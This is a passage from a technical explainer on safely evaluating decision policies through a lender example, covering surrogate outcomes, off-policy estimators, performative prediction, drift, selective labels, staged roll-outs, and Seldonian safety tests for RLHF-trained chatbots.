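The first experiment, in August 2018, covered about 45,000 subscribers. The newspaper chose 806 of them at random, with higher probabilities for people who seemed likely to cancel, and cut their weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks. The surrogates were each subscriber's revenue over the next six months and the number of articles they read in each of 20 sections of the website. Yang and colleagues fitted the index to older subscriber records and used it to learn a policy that offered the discount to 21% of subscribers. The index predicted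 a gain of $40 per subscriber over three years compared with offering no discounts, with a 95% interval from $10 to $75.

After 18 months, they repeated the analysis with actual revenue:

- The policy learned from six-month surrogates earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than the one learned from actual 18-month revenue, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies agreed on 72% of subscribers.
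- One month of surrogates was not enough. The discount lasted eight weeks, so the data did not yet show how people reacted when the price went back up.
- Policies that simply maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat offering no discounts.

In July 2019, a second experiment with about 95,000 subscribers used the learned policy, with some added randomness, to decide who received one of six offers. The policy learned from this experiment had a predicted gain of $30 per subscriber over three years. Yang and colleagues estimate the total gain from both experiments at $4–5 million, but that figure is a projection from the index.

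The 18-month check is encouraging, but it is easier to pass than the lender's would be. Revenue over 18 months includes revenue from the first six months, which the surrogates already recorded, whereas no part of a borrower's two-year savings growth is fixed after six months.

An index also doesn't have to be as accurate for choosing the best policy as for testing a constraint. Yang and colleagues prove that the index leads to the best policy if, for each type of subscriber, it correctly shows which of any two offers is better, even if it is wrong about how much better. A lender with a threshold of 0.50 has to know the size of the error, because an index that overstates every policy by 0.10 would rank them all correctly and still let unacceptable ones pass.

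### Correcting for direct effects

If some old records contain the action, the surrogates and the long-run outcome, the lender can estimate what the surrogates miss. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, split the expected outcome into two parts:

expected outcome = g(x,s) + h(x,a,s),

where g is the part that the surrogates explain and h is the remaining effect of the action a. Surrogacy is the special case in which h is always zero. Their estimator, LOPE, averages

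w(x,s) × (Y − ĥ(x,a,s)) + ĥ(x,π_c)

over the old records. Here ĥ is a fitted estimate of h, and ĥ(x,π_c) is its average under the candidate policy. The weight w(x,s) is the probability of surrogates s under the candidate divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. Ordinary importance sampling weights people by their actions instead.

Suppose the lender had already given the loan with the hidden fee to a random tenth of applicants and knew their two-year outcomes. Under the candidate policy, everyone would get this loan. In the old records, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 42% of people met the savings standard, compared with 60% under the candidate policy. The surrogate weights are therefore 0.60/0.42 = 1.43 for those who met it and 0.40/0.58 = 0.69 for the rest.

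| Method | Expected estimate | Mean squared weight |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate index fitted without the new loan | 0.60 | none used |
| LOPE with ĥ = 0 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| LOPE with the correct ĥ | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.45 | 10 |

LOPE is unbiased if surrogacy holds or if ĥ gives the right difference between any two actions for people with the same features and surrogates. Surrogacy fails in this example, so whether LOPE is unbiased depends on ĥ. The small surrogate weights can make the estimate look more reliable than it is, because the lender can learn about the fee's harm only from the tenth of applicants who had the loan.

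In simulations with 30 actions and moderate violations of surrogacy, LOPE's mean squared error with 200 records was 36% below a doubly robust estimator's. With 1,000 records, it was 71% below that of a method that relied on surrogacy. Saito and colleagues also used data from about four million users of a music streaming platform to predict listening in week three from behaviour in week one. For three recommendation policies, the doubly robust estimator's error was 9–15% higher than LOPE's, and the surrogate method's was 11–19% higher. But two weeks is a short gap, and the researchers recommend tests on longer-term outcomes.

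### Policies that continue after the early measurement

*Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that the surrogate index, even when its assumptions are met, estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the surrogates are measured. A job-training course has ended by then, but a lending policy continues. Suppose a new lending policy costs each borrower 10 a month, and a loss at six months normally persists. An index based on six-month balances predicts a loss of 60 after two years, but the borrower will have lost 240.

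Their alternative needs no old records. It uses a short experiment to estimate how people move from one state to the next with and without the treatment, then projects those movements into the future. This works only if the state is Markov, as defined earlier, and the treatment's effects on movements and outcomes stay the same over time. The experiment must also include people in every state that matters later.

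In a simulated subscription service, Tran and colleagues' method needed only two periods of data to estimate the effects of treatments lasting from one to 120 periods. A surrogate index using the same data gave the effect of a one-period treatment, however long the treatment actually lasted. When the researchers hid a state variable that drove later revenue, their method severely understated the benefit. A lender that missed such a variable could understate a harm in the same way.

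*Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) combines old records with a short trial of the new policy. Ordinary surrogacy requires that people with the same history after the first h steps have the same expected future under every possible policy. The paper's weaker version, soft surrogacy, requires this only for the old and new policies.

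Their simplest estimator learns from the old records to predict the final return from the first h steps, then averages its predictions over the new trial. A doubly robust version adds weights that compare how common each early history is under the two policies. The new policy may use actions that never appear in the old records, as long as the early histories it produces appear there and rewards depend only on people's states.

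Nam and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimator's error for finite samples, but the bound assumes soft surrogacy. Without that assumption, the method estimates the value of following the new policy for h steps and then returning to the old one. In the lender's case, the estimate would leave out any harm the new policy did after month six.

They tested the estimators on simulators of HIV treatment (200 steps) and sepsis care (20 steps). Each test used 500 short trajectories from the new policy and several thousand full ones from the old policy. After 10% of the steps in the HIV simulator, the reported errors were one-sixth to one-eighth of those from extrapolating early rewards. Soft surrogacy probably did not hold exactly in either simulator, so these results suggest that moderate violations don't necessarily ruin an estimate. The results don't show how large a violation a lender's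 own policy would cause.

### Estimating small changes to present practice

A lender that only wants to approve slightly more people can avoid both surrogates and products of many weights. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* describes Chronos LTV, a system Uber built to estimate the effect of late food deliveries on customers' future behaviour. The system estimates how fast the long-run average would change if delays became slightly more or less common.

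The probability of a series of decisions is a product, but the derivative of a product is a sum in which each term changes one factor. The method can therefore weight one decision at a time. If Aₜ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and pₜ is the approval probability, the lender averages

Σₜ [Aₜ/pₜ − (1 − Aₜ)/(1 − pₜ)] × (outcomes that follow decision t)

over its customers. With pₜ = 0.5, each approval counts as +2 and each refusal as −2.

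In the earlier example, savings grow unless a customer gets two loans in a row. Customers with one loan contribute nothing to the average because their two decisions sum to zero, and customers with two loans contribute nothing because their outcome is zero. The remaining quarter of customers get two refusals. Their decisions sum to −4 and their savings grow, so the average is 0.25 × (−4) = −1. This means each extra percentage point of approval lowers the average outcome by about 0.01.

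| Approval probability | Predicted average | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.6975 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The lender gets the right slope even if its records of the second decision leave out the first. But a straight-line estimate from the current policy is reliable only for small changes to that policy.

The method allows for hidden moods and habits that Uber's customers may have. It assumes that delays are as good as random given the recorded features of an order. It also assumes that the effect of a delay fades, so the analyst can count outcomes over a limited number of days.

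The published results come from a simulated market with 100,000 customers. A faster dispatch system cut delays by about four percentage points. Chronos predicted a long-run rise in customer value of 5.34% with outcomes counted over eight weeks, and 5.60% with outcomes counted over ten. The rise in a simulated long experiment was 5.82%. The effect was only 0.9% in the first week and took 12 to 14 weeks to level off. Results depended heavily on how the analyst estimated the delay probabilities. A neural network trained to predict delays gave effects about three times too large.

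In a second test, the simulated company switched courier supply between normal and higher levels every three hours for 28 days. The experiment measured the fall in delays well but estimated the gain in customer value at 2.4%, when the true long-run gain was 10.9%. Its 95% interval contained the true gain in only 6% of 200 simulations. Multiplying the measured fall in delays by Chronos's estimate of the long-run cost of delays gave intervals that contained the true gain 92% of the time. The lender could also combine a short trial with old records in this way, but the records would still have to include two years of outcomes.

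### Checking whether an early measurement points the right way

A surrogate can predict well for individuals and still rank policies in the wrong order. For example, borrowers with higher balances at six months may do better at two years under every type of loan, even though the loan whose borrowers have the highest average balance at six months has the worst results at two years.

In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) set out five checks for systems that learn from an early reward. The first is to rank the actions by average early reward and by average later outcome, then compare the two rankings. In a simulated example, the correlation between early reward and later outcome was +0.77 across individuals but −1.0 across actions, and choosing the action with the best early reward gave outcomes 50% below those of random choice.

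Lee and colleagues found a similar conflict at a large online marketplace that used a same-day signal to choose between five push notifications. The signal rose with purchases or other conversions over the next 30 days across individuals, but the correlation across the five notifications was about −0.8. Using a longer window for the signal reversed the sign. Five actions are too few for a firm conclusion, so they treat a clearly negative correlation as a reason to stop and a positive one as permission for a live test.

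Their other checks cover whether decisions need to be personalised, whether the early reward appears often enough to learn from, whether the confidence intervals contain the true value as often as claimed, and how long the results will take. On click records from a fashion retailer, a method that relied only on a fitted outcome model gave a 95% interval of 0.00438 to 0.00474 for a policy whose actual click rate was 0.00420. Intervals from importance weighting were about 20 times wider but contained the true value. Adding customers makes an experiment more precise but does not shorten the time an outcome takes to appear.

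Experience from online platforms suggests that reversals are uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time. At Netflix, decisions after two weeks agreed with decisions after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

The exceptions matter more to a lender with a safety constraint. When Facebook removed some quality signals from one group's feed, the group's activity was higher after a month and lower after two years. Participants also said that reversals are more common in pricing and in games that push players to spend heavily. Both resemble lending more than a change to a website's layout does. An effect can also change in size without reversing. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements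 could more than double between two months and a year.

Platforms often have too few long experiments to detect a misleading surrogate, and the workshop concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

### The limit a constraint test would need

To use a surrogate index in a safety test, the lender needs a number b that limits how far the index overstates the true average. The policy passes if

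L − b ≥ τ,

where L is the lower confidence bound on the average of the index. With 1,000 people on the new loan, an average index of 0.60 gives a 95% bound of about 0.587, ignoring error in the fitted index. The loan can pass only if b is at most 0.087. The actual error was 0.15, so a lender that knew this would reject the loan, while one that assumed b = 0.05 would approve it.

*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) notes that an informative sensitivity analysis usually has to assume some limit on direct effects, hidden common causes and changes in the link between surrogate and outcome. It suggests measuring the surrogate index's error in each past trial once the outcomes arrive, and studying how the errors vary across trials, since one accurate prediction does not show that the next will be accurate.

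If the new policy's error is as likely as any past error to be the largest, the chance that it exceeds all k past errors is 1/(k + 1). With δ = 0.05, the lender could allow 2.5% for that chance and 2.5% for sampling error in L. It would then need accurately measured errors from 39 past policies, and b would be the largest of them. Few lenders have tested that many policies for two years each. The calculation would also fail for a new kind of loan with a fee that none of the earlier loans had.

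Without a defensible b, the lender can still use surrogates to stop a bad trial early. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) proposes this use for policies whose actions do not appear in past data. In simulations of HIV treatment, kidney dialysis and battery charging, its methods detected poor policies sooner and more accurately than earlier methods. The lender could offer the new loan to 1,000 people, stop if early results are bad, and otherwise wait for two-year outcomes before running the safety test. The early check would miss the hidden fee, and about 50 fewer people would have growing savings. If the lender had relied on the index and given the loan to 100,000 people, that number would be 5,000.

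## When using the policy changes the people and conditions it was tested on

Suppose the lender has waited two years and recorded every outcome. Its records still describe past applicants, who lived under the old policy. An estimate based on these records applies to the future only under stationarity, the assumption that people and conditions will respond to the candidate policy's actions as they did in the recorded data.

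### Four ways stationarity can fail

Importance weights replace the old policy's action probabilities with the candidate policy's. The estimate still uses p(s), the share of applicants in situation s, and m(s,a), the average outcome after action a in that situation, as they were when the lender made its records.

| What happens | Example | What the estimate wrongly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions drift by themselves | A recession makes saving harder for everyone | m is the same next year as in the records |
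| The mix of people changes | More people without steady jobs apply | p is the same |
| One person's treatment affects another | A borrower opens a stall and takes customers from a neighbour | m depends only on a person's own action |
| The policy changes how people respond | Easier approval encourages people to borrow from several lenders at once | m is the same under every policy |

Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another's outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert who all follow a navigation system's fastest route until it is jammed. The advice would have been right if only one driver had followed it. Interference can also make the outcomes of traders in one market rise and fall together. A thousand such outcomes contain less information than a thousand independent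 ones, so the usual bounds are too narrow.

### More data can make a wrong answer more certain

Suppose that success after approval falls from 0.60 to 0.51 as the approval rate rises from 50% to 80%, perhaps because the extra borrowers open similar businesses and compete for the same customers. The candidate's true average is then

0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.488,

which is below the threshold of 0.50. But the lender made all its records while it was approving half of applicants, so they still point to 0.56. Under the normal approximation with δ = 0.05, the safety test gives these results:

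| Old records in the test | Typical lower bound | Chance that the candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.445 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.524 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.549 | nearly 100% |

The candidate is unacceptable, so it should pass at most 5% of the time.

Support does not prevent this. The old policy sometimes approved and sometimes refused every kind of applicant, so the lender has examples of both actions, but none of a year in which it approved 80% of applicants. If 1,000 people apply each year and the lender approves each with probability 0.5, the share it approves is nearly always between 45% and 55%.

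If success after approval falls linearly with the approval rate q, as 0.75 − 0.3q, the overall average is 0.4 + 0.35q − 0.3q². This is at least 0.50 only when q is between one-half and two-thirds. Estimating the average from the old records instead gives 0.4 + 0.2q, which would make it seem that approving more people is always better.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general framework for models that influence what they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. The performative risk is the model's average loss on that distribution:

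PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it induces, so retraining it on that data gives the same model.

The stable and optimal models can differ. In one of the paper's examples, a feature X is +1 or −1, and the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The model predicts ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The term εθX is the prediction's effect on the outcome. Each retraining changes θ to μ + εθ, so θ converges to the stable value μ/(1 − ε). The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, retraining from θ = 0.2 gives 0.22, then 0.222, and settles near 0.2222, while the optimum is 0.25. The optimal model slightly overstates the effect of X, but it also moves the outcome probabilities further from 50–50,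 which makes outcomes easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The distribution is ε-sensitive, meaning that a change of size d in the parameters moves it by at most εd. They measure the move by how much probability has to shift and how far.
- The loss is smooth. Its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data.
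- The loss is strongly convex, so it curves upwards everywhere, by at least γ.

If ε < γ/β, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. For instance, if the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever.

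When the loss also changes smoothly with the data, every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L measures how fast the loss changes. So retraining can be a reasonable way to find a model with low loss.

### Why a stable policy can violate the constraint

Low loss is a different goal from good outcomes for applicants. A constraint that must hold after deployment is

g(π) = τ − E[outcome], with the outcome drawn from D(π),

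while a safety test on old records puts the candidate's actions into the old policy's distribution. As with a surrogate, the lender could subtract a limit on the difference from its lower confidence bound, if it could defend one. In the example, the difference is 0.56 − 0.488 = 0.072, more than the whole margin of 0.06, so with a valid limit the candidate would rarely pass, however many records the lender had.

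Retraining does not solve the problem. At every approval rate, an individual applicant does better with a loan. Even if the lender approved everyone, borrowers would succeed 45% of the time and a refused applicant 40%. A lender that retrains to maximise average savings will therefore approve everyone, whichever round of records it uses. Further retraining leaves that policy unchanged, with average savings of 0.45.

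A lender that retrains to meet the threshold with as few loans as possible can also go wrong. It adopts the candidate, sees an average of 0.488, and works out from the new records how many people it needs to approve:

| Approval rate in use | Success after approval | Average outcome | Rate that seems sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.510 | 0.488 | 91% |
| 91% | 0.477 | 0.470 | 129% |

After two rounds, no policy seems acceptable, although any approval rate between one-half and two-thirds would have been acceptable. If the lender had started below two-thirds, the same procedure would have converged to one-half. An error of one percentage point shrinks to 0.75 points in the next round near one-half, but grows to 1.33 points near two-thirds. The condition ε < γ/β rules out this kind of growth.

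Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that data collected under a model are enough to check whether it is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model. Checking a constraint is like checking stability, because data collected under a policy can show whether the policy satisfies the constraint. However, the lender has to use the policy to collect those data.

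The basic framework also doesn't account for the lasting effects of earlier policies, because it assumes that the same model always induces the same distribution. A borrower who defaulted under last year's policy, for example, may still be in debt under this year's.

### Guarantees when the mix of people changes

A change in the mix of applicants is the easiest of the four failures to handle, because the lender can still learn from its records how each kind of person responds. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends Seldonian algorithms to this case with a method called Shifty. It assumes that each group's share may change but the people within each group stay the same. The user gives either the new shares or a range for them.

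Suppose half of the lender's past applicants had steady jobs. Under the candidate policy, the average outcome would be 0.72 for them and 0.40 for everyone else, or 0.56 overall. If only 30% of future applicants have steady jobs, the overall average falls to 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.496, and the candidate fails.

A lender that knew the new shares could multiply each record's weight by its group's new share divided by the group's old share, which is 0.6 for people with steady jobs and 1.4 for the rest. If it knew only that the share would be between 40% and 60%, it would have to test the worst case. At 40%, the average is 0.528 and the candidate is still acceptable, but the smaller margin raises the number of typical records needed from 366 to about 1,610.

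Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on data from the US census and university entrance exams. Its models avoided unfair behaviour after the mix changed, while models from existing methods did not. The guarantee does not cover changes within a group. If a recession hits people with steady jobs hardest, their average is no longer 0.72 and the corrected estimate is wrong too.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, propose a method for keeping a model's overall rate of positive predictions stable when the mix of groups in the population changes. In their example, a model gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group's share of the population rises from 0 to 1, the overall rate falls linearly from 80% to 40%. The size of the slope is the demographic parity gap, which is the difference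 between the two groups' rates. Their method trains classifiers on records reweighted to represent different populations, then combines the classifiers so that the line is nearly flat and close to a chosen level.

They trained models on census data from California and tested them on 11 other states with different racial compositions. Their method stayed closest to the chosen rate in every state, though its results still varied somewhat because the states differed in more than racial composition. On another census dataset, the method lost more accuracy than its competitors under a strict demographic parity limit. The guarantee covers how many people receive a positive prediction, so a lender would still need a separate test of what happens to them afterwards.

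### Forecasting a drift that the policy does not cause

When conditions change over time, pooling old records can hide a decline. Suppose the candidate policy would have averaged 0.60 for people who applied five years ago, then 0.58, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.52 over the next four years. The pooled average is 0.56, but if the trend continues, people who apply three years after the last group will average 0.46.

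Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, present a method called SPIN that forecasts the trend:

1. Use importance weights to estimate how the candidate would have performed in each past period.
2. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it into the future.
3. Do the same for the current policy, which the user already considers safe.
4. Adopt the candidate only if the lower bound on its future performance is above the upper bound for the current policy.

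Like other Seldonian algorithms, SPIN uses separate data to choose a policy and to test it. To calculate the bounds, it randomly flips the signs of the errors around the fitted curve to produce thousands of alternative histories, then repeats the forecast for each.

The method assumes that past actions do not cause the drift and that performance follows a smooth curve of the chosen type. Assuming only that the environment changes slowly would not be enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the largest possible return is 100, and the paper's bound allows a policy's return to change by 99 from one period to the next when the transition probabilities change by only 0.01.

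In a simulated recommender system, users' interests followed a seasonal cycle. The table shows how often each algorithm chose a policy that turned out worse than the current one. The permitted rate was 5%.

| Speed of drift | SPIN | Safety test that assumes stationarity | Forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
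| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed stationarity failed most often when drift was slow, so a lender can't safely ignore gradual drift. Under slow drift, the estimates stayed precise enough that bad candidates passed. Fast drift made the estimates so variable that the test usually kept the old policy.

SPIN slightly exceeded the permitted rate at the two higher speeds. Its guarantee holds only as the number of past periods grows, and SPIN also reuses test data. A lender with five yearly groups of applicants has only five points on its curve, very few for a three-year forecast. A sudden change, such as a new lending law, would violate the smoothness assumption.

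### Evaluation when past actions cause the drift

A forecast can also go wrong if the old policy caused the trend. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that earns 8 a day by walking or 10 by running. Running wears out its motors, which lowers the reward for both actions on later days. If each run lowers all later rewards by 1%, a robot that always runs earns less than 8 a day from day 24 onwards. On any single day, running still earns more than walking, so a method that attributes the wear to outside causes will keep choosing to run.

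Records from a running robot also show walking getting worse over time. To predict the results of a policy that always walks, the analyst needs to know how the reward for walking would have changed if the robot had been walking.

The paper's method, OPEN, first estimates how well the new policy would have done in each past period. It then estimates how that performance would have changed by the next period if the new policy had been in use, and applies the same pattern of change repeatedly to predict future performance. Because the performance estimates are noisy, ordinary regression of each one on the previous one can be biased even with unlimited data. OPEN corrects this with importance weights and instrumental variables, a technique for regression when the inputs contain errors.

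The central assumption is higher-order stationarity, meaning that conditions may change but the way they change in response to actions is fixed. A policy's current performance must also be enough to predict its next performance under whichever policy is in use. In simulations modelled on real applications, OPEN often predicted future performance much better than earlier methods, including when conditions changed only because of outside causes.

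OPEN would work poorly on the lender's problem. Whether an approved applicant succeeds depends on how many people in the market get loans, so a "period" would have to include every decision in a year. The importance weight for a year with 1,000 applicants is a product of 1,000 ratios, and almost no recorded year would resemble a year under the candidate policy. OPEN suits cases where a person's earlier treatment changes that same person's later responses.

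### Outcomes that only approved applicants reveal

In the example, the lender surveys both approved and refused applicants. Many lenders know only whether approved applicants repaid. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. These labels make it harder to notice a policy's effect on a group.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equality between groups among approved applicants does not imply equality among all applicants. Checking equal opportunity only on approved applicants is meaningless, because the approval rate among those who would repay is 100% in each group by definition.

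A lender could use a model to fill in the missing outcomes, but the model's errors then affect the gap that the lender sees. For the share of people able to repay,

observed gap = true gap + (r_A e_A − r_B e_B),

where r is a group's refusal rate and e is the amount by which the model overestimates repayment among refused applicants. Suppose that 60% of group A and 70% of group B could repay. The lender refuses 60% of A and 20% of B, and its model overestimates repayment among those it refused by 0.2 in A and 0.1 in B. The errors add 0.12 to A's figure and 0.02 to B's, so both groups appear to be at 72%. An algorithm trained to close the observed gap would see nothing to fix.

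Keeping the observed gap and the error term each within ω/2 guarantees a true gap of at most ω. Nobody observes the error among refused applicants, so Valdrighi and colleagues bound it by reweighting people whom any earlier policy accepted. This works only if some earlier policy sometimes accepted each kind of person, so their algorithm encourages some exploration. In partly simulated environments, it did about as well as an algorithm that could see every outcome. But the method assumes that people with the same features and group always have the same chance of repaying, so it would not solve the lender's problem with competition between borrowers.

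### Simulating the long run

Nobody can try dozens of lending policies for decades, so researchers simulate them. Google's *ML-fairness-gym* was an early tool for this, a set of components for building simple simulations of decision systems. D'Amour and colleagues used it in 2020 to study lending, college admissions and the allocation of attention. They found that meeting a fairness criterion at each step does not guarantee fairness over the long run. Their examples were deliberately simple, and later simulators have added more of the ways people respond.

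In Palit and colleagues' lending simulator, people who are often refused become less likely to apply again. The lender then collects less information about them, which makes it harder to learn a fair policy. When the lender trained under equal opportunity, women gradually stopped applying. An algorithm designed to account for these responses did better on every measure than ordinary reinforcement learning, which ended up approving almost everyone who applied.

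This affects how the lender should define its constraint. An average over applicants leaves out anyone who has given up applying, so the average could rise because the worst-off stop applying. The lender could instead follow a sample of people who were eligible before the policy began.

Connections between people can also undo earlier progress. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models two groups competing over time and reports that groups with equal advantages reach parity on average in the long run, although chance pushes them apart for a while. If network effects give one group even a very small advantage, a gap can persist. A lender that has closed a gap between groups would therefore have to keep checking whether it has reopened.

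A fairer policy can also turn out better for the lender once people have responded to it. Valdrighi and colleagues study when this happens if costs are delayed. Suppose fairness means reducing the burden on the worse-off group. If approving applicants at the lender's break-even point leads to lower costs for the lender later than refusing them, then giving fairness somewhat more weight benefits both the lender and that group. If fairness instead means equal burdens, the lender may also have to refuse more people in the better-off group, so it benefits only if it gains more from the worse-off group than it loses from the better-off one.

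All these results depend on the assumed responses. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates lending, opioid risk scoring and predictive policing, takes its assumptions from published studies and describes its results as "what-if" analysis. In the lending example, the candidate is acceptable if success after approval falls by no more than 0.025 for every ten-point rise in the approval rate. A simulation can find this limit, but the old records cannot show whether the actual fall would stay within it.

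### Staged roll-out and randomising whole towns

The lender can learn how people respond by increasing approvals in stages.

| Approval rate | Average predicted from old records | Success after approval | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.502 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.498 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.488 |

The true average hardly moves at first, but success after approval falls from the first stage, so the lender should track that too. To detect the drop from 0.60 to 0.57 with 80% probability, the lender needs about 3,300 approved applicants at each rate. Each stage also takes more than two years, because the outcomes take that long. If success falls during the second stage, the lender can't tell whether its policy or a recession caused it.

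A simultaneous comparison accounts for the recession. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) considers a system's deployment effect, the difference between using it and not using it. The paper points out that the original framework of performative prediction cannot define this effect, because in that framework some model is always in use.

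An ordinary pilot would be misleading here because the harm appears only when most of the market gets the policy. Suppose the lender applies the candidate to a random 5% of applicants and keeps the old policy for the rest. The overall approval rate rises only to 51.5%, so success after approval is still about 0.596. The pilot's average is 0.8 × 0.596 + 0.2 × 0.40 ≈ 0.556, which makes the candidate look good.

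The lender should therefore randomise whole towns, with some at 80% and others at 50%. If businesses compete only within their own town, the 80% towns will show the true average of 0.488. If borrowers also take customers from neighbouring towns, the lender needs to randomise larger or more widely separated areas.

Randomising towns takes more people, because outcomes within a town tend to be similar. Suppose the lender tries the candidate in 20 towns with 50 applicants each, and the correlation between two outcomes in the same town is 0.05. The variance of the average is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as large as with independent outcomes, so 1,000 applicants give an estimate about as precise as 290 independent ones would. A policy with a true average of 0.56 would pass the safety test about two-thirds of the time, instead of 98%.

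### A rule for withdrawing the policy

The lender should decide before launch what results would make it go back to the old policy. One rule is to withdraw the candidate if the data show with 95% confidence that it is harmful. Another is to withdraw it unless the data show with 95% confidence that it is acceptable. With 2,000 independent outcomes recorded under the new policy, these rules give very different protection:

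| Rule | Chance of withdrawal if the true average is 0.488 | Chance of withdrawal if it is 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw if the upper bound is below 0.50 | 28% | almost 0% |
| Withdraw unless the lower bound is at least 0.50 | 99.7% | less than 0.1% |

The second rule keeps the original safety test's burden of proof. SPIN places the same burden on new candidates, keeping the current policy whenever the evidence is unclear. To check every month, the lender needs a confidence sequence, and it should use one that bounds the average to date because the average may be changing.

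Neither rule can take effect before the outcomes arrive. With 2,000 applicants a year, the first 2,000 outcomes are complete after three years, and by then 6,000 people have been through the new policy. If the share with growing savings is 0.488, that is about 72 fewer people than the threshold requires. The lender could reduce this shortfall by limiting how many people enter before the first results. It can also pause new loans at early warning signs, such as a fall in applications from one group, a change in the mix of applicants or lower balances at six months.

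Going back to the old policy may not restore the old conditions. If competition has already closed some businesses, a 50% approval rate could give an average outcome below 0.50 for years, so the lender needs to keep measuring outcomes after it withdraws the candidate policy.

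## Guarantees for language models and other generative systems

Suppose the lender wants to offer borrowers a chatbot that answers questions about money. The chatbot is also a policy, where the situation is the prompt a borrower types and the action is the whole response. A developer can run a new chatbot on old prompts and score its answers within hours, without importance weights or a two-year wait. But the scores only measure the answers, and the lender also cares about what happens to borrowers who follow them.

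### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred response a higher score. They assume that people prefer a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

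A clear answer to a request for help with a crime is both helpful and harmful, so a single score has to trade one against the other. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. They trained a reward model on the first set of rankings and a cost model on the second. They wanted every response to have a cost of zero or below. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so they limited the expected cost instead and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier during training. Human evaluators judged Alpaca-7B, a small model, more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training.

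Safe RLHF aims at the limit during training but puts no bound on the probability that the finished model exceeds it.

### A test on held-out prompts

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, turn Safe RLHF into a Seldonian algorithm. They split the prompts into two parts and use the first to train the model for helpfulness, subject to

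average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

In this section, τ is the highest acceptable average cost. The inflation factor K makes the training constraint stricter than the real one, so that the finished model is likely to pass the test:

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n.

Here B is the number of responses in a training batch, n is the number of test prompts, and t is the quantile of Student's t distribution for confidence 1 − δ, about 1.28 when δ = 0.1. The multipliers 4 and 2 come from trial and error.

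The finished model then answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. If the t bound on the average cost is at most τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found, and the developer can keep the old model. (The published pseudocode compares the bound with zero, so a developer who uses another threshold must subtract τ from the costs first.)

This has the same guarantee and assumptions as any safety test with a t bound. One assumption is that future users send the same mix of prompts, which would not hold if people learned to rephrase harmful requests.

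The test does not use importance weights because the new model produces its own answers. With recorded answers from the old model, the weight of each answer would be a product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word). If the mean squared ratio were 1.05 per token, the mean squared weight of a 200-token answer would be about 17,000, and 4,000 recorded answers would have an effective sample size of 0.23.

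### Thirty trials in which every candidate passed

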